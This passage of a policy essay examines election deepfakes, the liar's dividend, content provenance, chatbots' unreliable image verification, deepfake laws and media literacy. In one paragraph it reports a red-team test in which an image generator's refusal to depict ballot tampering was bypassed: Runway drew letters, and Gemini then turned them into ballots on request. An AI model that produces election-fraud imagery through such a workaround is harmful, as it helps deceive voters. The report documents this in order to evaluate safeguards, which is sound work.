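Hiebert's argument depends on doubt spreading from a particular clip to politics in general, and the experiments offer little sign of this. Schiff and colleagues expected false claims of misinformation to lower trust in the media, but trust after those claims did not differ significantly from trust after silence. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a false claim than after an apology, possibly because an apology confirms that the press got the story right. Grohmann and colleagues also found no direct effect. Participants who thought the genuine video was fake did trust the media slightly less, but their distrust of the media may have led them to doubt the video.

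These tests involve a single exposure, while Hiebert has in mind a public that fakes wear down over years. Trust was also low to begin with, as only 23 to 33 percent of people who saw no false claim said they trusted the media. There is better evidence that general awareness of misinformation does harm. Grohmann and colleagues cite two studies in which awareness of the threat made accurate information seem less credible. That supports Hiebert's forecast that people will doubt what is true, but it does not show that they will then give up. Schiff and colleagues asked whether participants would vote for the politician in the scandal, not whether they would still vote at all.

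Turnout figures are a cruder test, but they do measure voting. Slovakia's distrustful population makes it seem a likely place for the withdrawal Hiebert describes, but turnout there rose from about 65.8 percent in 2020 to about 68.5 percent in 2023. Britain's turnout fell from about 67 percent in 2019 to about 60 percent in 2024, but researchers had found few viral AI fakes there. Argentina's turnout can't test the claim because voting is compulsory there.

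Turnout also depends on other things, such as how close people expect the result to be, so a rise in Slovakia does not prove that fakes kept nobody at home. Nor does turnout show how many people vote from habit but have stopped reading the news, which is part of what worries Hiebert. A proper test would follow the same people for several years and ask how common they think fakes are. If Hiebert is right, those whose estimates rise should later be the most likely to stop following the news or stop voting.

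### The case against raising the alarm

People who warn about deepfakes may be adding to public distrust. Chris Tenove, assistant director of the Centre for the Study of Democratic Institutions at the University of British Columbia, makes this case in *Protecting elections in the age of generative AI*, an interview with the university's public policy school (SPPGA). He says that people who believe deepfakes or disinformation are widespread are more likely to distrust the whole information system, including the news media, and may come to distrust election results too. He wants citizens to be sceptical without feeling powerless, and he points out that people can and do find accurate information.

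Tenove thinks the danger is real. He sees many harmful uses of generative AI in elections and relatively few good ones, and he wants those who deceive voters to be held accountable. Heidi Tworek, who wrote a report on the subject with him and others, told Canadian parliamentarians that the technology was "pervasive, but not necessarily persuasive", in testimony recorded by openparliament.ca. She added that it still lowers the quality of online information and makes it easier to harass women who stand for office.

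Tenove and Hiebert both fear that citizens will come to trust nothing. Hiebert blames the fakes, but by Tenove's argument exaggerated talk about them is also partly to blame. The 2024 evidence favours Tenove, since most voters probably encountered far more warnings about deepfakes than deceptive deepfakes. Nina Schick's 90 percent forecast, which Hiebert repeated, is the sort of statement that would raise a reader's estimate of *f*.

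The best reply is that reassurance can mislead people too. Suppose that fakes appear 10 percent of the time when a scandal is false, but the voter in the illustration believes the figure is 1 percent. She will be 96 percent sure of a scandal when she should be 68 percent sure, and a forger can exploit her confidence. The true figure may also be rising. Global News' *As AI ‘very quickly’ blurs truth and fiction* (2026) reports that senior Canadian officials are "very concerned" about how increasingly sophisticated AI-generated content will affect elections. Jackson and Woolley argue in *AI’s Real Dangers for Democracy* that economic trends in media and technology threaten already weak sources of trustworthy information. If they are right, some loss of trust would be an accurate response to worse information, and a calmer tone from experts would not restore it.

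This reply justifies accurate warnings but not alarming ones. A fact-checker who shows that a particular recording is false gives people a reason to reject it without making them doubt others. The Slovak police's general warning about AI fakes didn't help voters tell which recordings were fake, and a politician hiding a real scandal could have used the same words.

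## Provenance, platform duties, law and public education

Hiebert says much more about the danger than about what to do. PYMNTS's account of his 2024 article contains no remedy, though the full article may. In his 2022 essay, he recommended a non-binding code of conduct, but for autonomous weapons. Other people devised the measures that governments and companies are now trying against deepfakes. Most target fakes, and only some make it harder for a politician to dismiss a genuine recording.

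### Content provenance

Content provenance is a verifiable record, attached to a file, of where it came from and how it was edited. The main technical standard comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and works in three stages:

1. **Signing at capture.** A camera that supports the standard computes a hash of the photograph, a short string of characters that changes if any part of the picture changes. It stores the hash in a record, with details such as the time and the device, and signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. An AI image generator can do the same and state in the record that the picture is synthetic.
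2. **Recording edits.** Editing software that supports the standard adds a new record, which lists the changes and refers back to the earlier one. The software signs this with its own key.
3. **Checking the signature.** A viewer's software computes the hash again and compares it with the one in the record. It then checks that the signature is valid and belongs to a signer it has reason to trust.

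If someone alters the picture without recording the change, the hashes no longer match. A valid signature shows who vouched for the file and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't show that the scene was real. A forger could use a signing camera to photograph a fake shown on a good screen. In Gabon, a signature from the government's own equipment would have reassured few of the people who suspected the government of faking the president's New Year's address.

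In principle, provenance addresses both fakes and the liar's dividend. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the state's plan is to label all AI-generated content "fake", label a significant portion of real content "real", and display the labels prominently online. Eddan Katz of Encypher, a company that works on provenance records, said in Local News Matters' *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* that this had "changed the paradigm". Software now looks for a record instead of having to guess from the picture whether AI made it.

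The provenance record is easy to lose, however. It is usually stored as metadata, which screenshots don't copy, many apps discard when they compress a file, and forgers can remove. Watermarks hidden in the image, such as Google's SynthID, survive some kinds of copying. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* reports that OpenAI has adopted both C2PA and SynthID for its images. Chatbot text has no equivalent. A Mozilla researcher who assessed the options in 2024 rated watermarks only "fair" and visible labels "poor", because people can hide or distort them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Digital detection tools struggle to identify AI-generated content, Mozilla analysis finds*.

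Adoption is also patchy. California's AI Transparency Act has applied to large AI developers since 2 August 2026. Duties for large online platforms begin in January 2027 (Orrick, *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws*, 2025), and those for cameras and other recording devices begin in 2028. The law therefore requires labels on AI-generated content well before it covers much authentic content. The law also lets each company mark its images in a way that other companies' tools cannot read.

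If provenance records were widely adopted, genuine recordings without one would become harder to believe. The voter in the earlier example thinks a scandal is 30 percent likely. She expects a genuine clip to surface half the time if the scandal is real, and a fake one 10 percent of the time if it is not. When hardly any clips carry a record, seeing one without it raises her belief to 68 percent. Now suppose that 90 percent of genuine clips carry a record and that forgers can never obtain one. Out of a thousand such rumours, 15 would produce a genuine clip without a record and 70 would produce a fake, so the same clip would lower her belief to about 18 percent. A waiter who filmed a minister on an old phone would therefore hurt his own case by releasing the clip, as would a source who removed the record to protect herself, and the minister could cast doubt on either clip just by pointing out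 that the record was missing.

### Asking a chatbot whether a picture is real

A voter who finds no label may ask a chatbot instead. For its 2026 study, the Brennan Center used AI tools to make false election material, including a picture of someone stuffing mail ballots into a drop box and a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters, then asked chatbots whether the fakes were authentic. Most chatbots got it wrong, Ahmed reports, even with images they had generated themselves. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that the chatbots sometimes credited the fakes to real photographers.

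Reading a hidden label should be much easier than judging a picture by eye. Norden said that Google's chatbot, Gemini, improved after California's law took effect because it began to check the metadata, and that its answers became less confident. Other chatbots were slower to change. In October, Ahmed (2026) found in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* that most chatbots were not looking for the labels the law requires.

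Fact-checkers have found the same failure outside the laboratory. RNZ (2025) carried an AFP report about a fabricated picture that appeared to show Elizaldy Co, a former Philippine lawmaker facing corruption charges, in Portugal. When people trying to trace him asked Google's AI mode about the picture, it wrongly identified it as authentic, although Google's own AI had made it. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, got false answers from several models about claims circulating online, in some cases after it had published a correction.

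Chatbots can also spread the content of a fake to people who never saw it. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video linked to Russia falsely accused James Talarico of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's false claims. A voter might well trust a chatbot's answer more than an anonymous post.

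The opposite mistake, calling a genuine picture fake, helps liars. In 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* described a test of seven AI models on ten photographs by professional photojournalists. Every model labelled at least one photograph AI-generated, and one model labelled six that way. GPT-5 dismissed a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza on the grounds that no reputable outlet had published it. A politician who wanted to discredit a real photograph could ask several chatbots about it and publish an answer that called it fake. These models are now old, but the Brennan Center's later results concern fakes, so they don't show whether newer models still reject real pictures.

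Dedicated detectors, which check for a company's own marks, should be more reliable. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports a survey of 13 companies, carried out with the rights group WITNESS after the Californian law took effect. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Among the rest, only one company's tool recognised every image from its own generator. A negative result from Google's detector means only that Google's mark is absent, so even if every tool worked perfectly, voters would have to try them one by one, which the tired voters Hiebert describes are unlikely to do.

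### What companies promised and what the rules require

AI companies could also refuse to make the fakes. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle 2026) repeated the Brennan Center's spring tests on six image generators in October and found real safety improvements only at OpenAI, whose ChatGPT now answered requests for pictures of election fraud with cartoons. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April. Some refusals were easy to get around. When asked for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, the image generator Runway drew ordinary letters instead, but Gemini then changed them to ballots on request.

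Leading technology firms had promised more than this in February 2024, when they signed an accord at the Munich Security Conference on deceptive AI in that year's elections. Fortune (2024) called it a "largely symbolic pact" to take "reasonable precautions". Norden said in August 2026 that the accord's website appeared to be gone and that nobody had recently reported on whether the firms were keeping their promises. He thought the changed political climate had relieved the firms of pressure to keep them. This is a discouraging precedent for voluntary codes, including the kind Hiebert proposed for weapons, because firms can easily sign and then forget a code that nobody monitors.

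The Institute for Security Studies notes that Meta, YouTube and X have each cut back their moderation teams and now rely more on users to flag false or manipulated material. Removing deepfakes does not stop people from dismissing genuine recordings as fake. Professional fact-checking can help with both problems, because fact-checkers can confirm genuine recordings as well as expose false ones. In one of the liar's dividend experiments, a fact-check eliminated the benefit of the lie.

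A network aimed at Canadians shows how many deepfakes still reach viewers on social media. *Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026) identified at least 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that used the faces of real influencers, with AI voices and redrawn lips, to read divisive scripts about the trade war with the United States. From 7 August 2026, the accounts posted 3,201 videos that received 22.1 million views, or about 6,900 per video. That total is substantial for a country of about 40 million people, although views do not show that anybody changed their mind.

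The European Union has replaced some voluntary promises with duties. Its AI Act introduced transparency requirements for AI-generated content on 2 August 2026, and providers had until 2 December to make their output detectable in some way. Indicator counted 82 signatories to the part of the accompanying code of practice that commits them to building a detector. The Digital Services Act, which the European Commission is enforcing, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections. The labelling rules mainly address fakes and help against the liar's dividend only indirectly. If nearly every generator labelled its output, a missing label would be some evidence that a clip was real, but that evidence would stay weak as long as forgers used tools that don't apply labels.

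The United States has no comparable federal law. Before California's rules took effect, Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* reported that neither chamber of Congress had considered a bill on AI-generated images outside the context of sexual abuse.

### Laws against election deepfakes

American states have been much more active. Sixteen had passed laws on AI in elections by the 2024 vote, according to PolitiFact, and many required a disclaimer on synthetic media published shortly before polling day. *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* (Powers Gardner and Cleland, 2026) reports that 31 states had election deepfake laws by the 2026 midterms.

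Courts have been sceptical of the broader state laws on election deepfakes. The First Amendment to the US Constitution strongly protects political speech, and in *United States v. Alvarez* the Supreme Court held that it generally protects even lies. California's AB 2839 applied to "materially deceptive" digital content from 120 days before an election to 60 days after it, and allowed almost anyone who received such content to sue. A federal court blocked the law in 2024 and struck it down in 2025. The court found that the law covered parody and satire, and that answering false speech with more speech was a less restrictive remedy. Hawaii's law was also struck down in January 2026.

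A 2019 Texas law remains in force. It covers only fabricated videos of a real person doing something that never happened, and only within 30 days of an election. The maker must intend to deceive and either to injure a candidate or to influence the result. Powers Gardner and Cleland admit that nobody has challenged it as strongly as California's law, and that a Texas court struck down a broader provision of the same statute.

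They conclude that legislators should punish particular kinds of deception whatever tool the deceiver uses. These deceptions include lies about when and how to vote, impersonation of candidates or officials, and invented endorsements. Prosecutors would have to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false and meant to deceive voters. The rules would apply just before voting, mainly to campaigns and their paid consultants, and would protect satire and news reporting. Such a law would treat a cloned voice and a hired impersonator alike, and it wouldn't need rewriting whenever the technology changed.

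This is the more convincing approach, particularly since cheapfakes still outnumber deepfakes. But narrow rules leave gaps. The Texas law covers only video, so it would not have applied to the robocall in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told New Hampshire voters to stay at home. New Hampshire prosecuted the consultant behind the call under existing laws against voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. A jury acquitted him of every charge in June 2025, after his lawyers argued that the national party had not sanctioned the primary and that Biden was not a declared candidate on the ballot. The Federal Communications Commission, however, fined him $6 million under its rules on disguising a caller's number.

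Nichols (2026) reports in *Canada bans “sophisticated deepfakes” of political figures* that the country's Strong and Free Elections Act bans "sophisticated deepfakes" of political figures but exempts parody and satire. The ban may not cover the network Steel found, which used the faces of influencers. Steel also concludes that the network's operators are almost certainly outside North America, so Canadian prosecutors would struggle to reach them.

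Timing is a further obstacle. Badgi (2026) argues in *Deepfakes Are Dominating Global Elections, and Regulation Is Playing Catch-Up* that governments struggle to enforce their rules before misleading content reaches voters. A conviction after the election may deter other forgers, but it can't change votes already cast.

None of these laws does much about the liar's dividend. American law usually protects the sort of lie a politician tells when he falsely calls a recording fake. A broad ban on deepfakes could even help him, because he could threaten to sue people who share a genuine clip, and some would take it down to avoid the expense.

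### Public resilience

The Institute for Security Studies' 2026 article on Africa relies more on citizens and journalists than on courts. It recommends national programmes in digital literacy, the skill of judging online information, and cites Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria as models. It also recommends that donor countries train African journalists and researchers. Many disinformation campaigns in Africa copy a template from the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, so people who have learned to spot that template abroad can recognise it when a government uses it at home.

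The article also recommends that governments support a resolution that the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights passed in March 2025. The resolution calls for guidelines on protecting the integrity of online information and invites civil society groups, regulators and African technology companies to monitor the platforms together. The institute considers the resolution worthy but expects it to face difficulty.

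Its warning about foreign-interference laws applies well beyond Africa. Governments often present these laws as a defence against disinformation, but they tend to be worded loosely enough for a ruler to treat criticism of his policies as a foreign plot. In Burkina Faso, the authorities have dissolved hundreds of civil society organisations under vague terms. When a law silences the groups able to check a ruler's propaganda, his fakes are less likely to be exposed and his denials are harder to challenge.

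Literacy training that teaches people to doubt everything could reduce belief in fakes but make the liar's dividend worse. *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news in the United States and India* (Guess, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of a short set of tips for spotting false news. The tips lowered belief in both false and mainstream headlines, but more so for the false ones, so people became better at telling them apart. The tips had no measurable effect among people in a largely rural part of northern India, so similar programmes may not work for people who are new to the internet.

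*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar drawback. In experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, fact-checks, literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation all reduced belief in false information, but they also made true information seem less credible. Both studies used written claims, so the effect on video could differ. Still, a course should be judged on how well its students recognise genuine material, because counting only the fakes they reject would miss this harm.

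Election offices can offer sceptical voters better evidence than video. Norden points out that nearly every American vote now leaves a paper record, with Louisiana the main exception, and that officials audit those records against the machine count. These records and audits help rebut invented evidence of fraud, such as the ballot-counting footage altered with AI during California's June 2026 primary, and help when a losing candidate dismisses a genuine count. But officials need money and staff to explain the checks to the public, and federal agencies have withdrawn much of their earlier support. Bode and Groome report that researchers who met just before the midterms wanted more resources for these offices and closer coordination with AI companies.

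The institute's most ambitious proposal is for other African governments to visibly improve security, services and economic opportunity, and to publicise the improvements on the platforms that strongmen use for propaganda. This would weaken the frustration that makes material such as the clips of Ibrahim Traoré attractive, though it wouldn't expose any particular fake. People can also judge a new clinic or a safer road for themselves, without detection software.

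### The catch-22

All these remedies assume that politics should respond more to the truth. *Deepfakes and Democracy: A Catch-22* argues that reforms that achieve this also give deepfakers more leverage. A forged recording has little effect on voters who ignore evidence, but forging evidence becomes worthwhile once voters start to act on it.

Suppose that 100 voters in a thousand would change their vote over good evidence of a scandal, and that 30 percent of them believe a particular fake. The fake changes 30 votes. If civic reform raises the number of such voters to 400, the same fake changes 120. The liar's dividend grows too, because a politician has no need to call a real recording fake unless it would lose him votes.

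But responsiveness also increases the power of genuine evidence. If a real recording convinces 70 percent of responsive voters, the reform raises its effect from 70 votes to 280. With equal numbers of real and fake recordings, the real ones gain more votes. Fakes would gain more only if persuasive fakes outnumbered genuine recordings by more than seven to three, and the small number of deceptive fakes found in 2024 suggests that most democracies were far below that ratio. Responsive voters should also pay more attention to corrections, which immovable partisans ignore.

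The argument does expose a weakness in the reassuring evidence about persuasion. Simon and Altay explain in *Don't Panic Yet* that elections are protected from fakes because it is hard to change many people's votes. Some of that protection comes from loyalties that also shield politicians from true scandals. If a country loosened those loyalties without improving its means of checking evidence, it would be easier to deceive. Fact-checking, provenance and reliable election records therefore need to improve before voters become more willing to change their minds, or at the same time.
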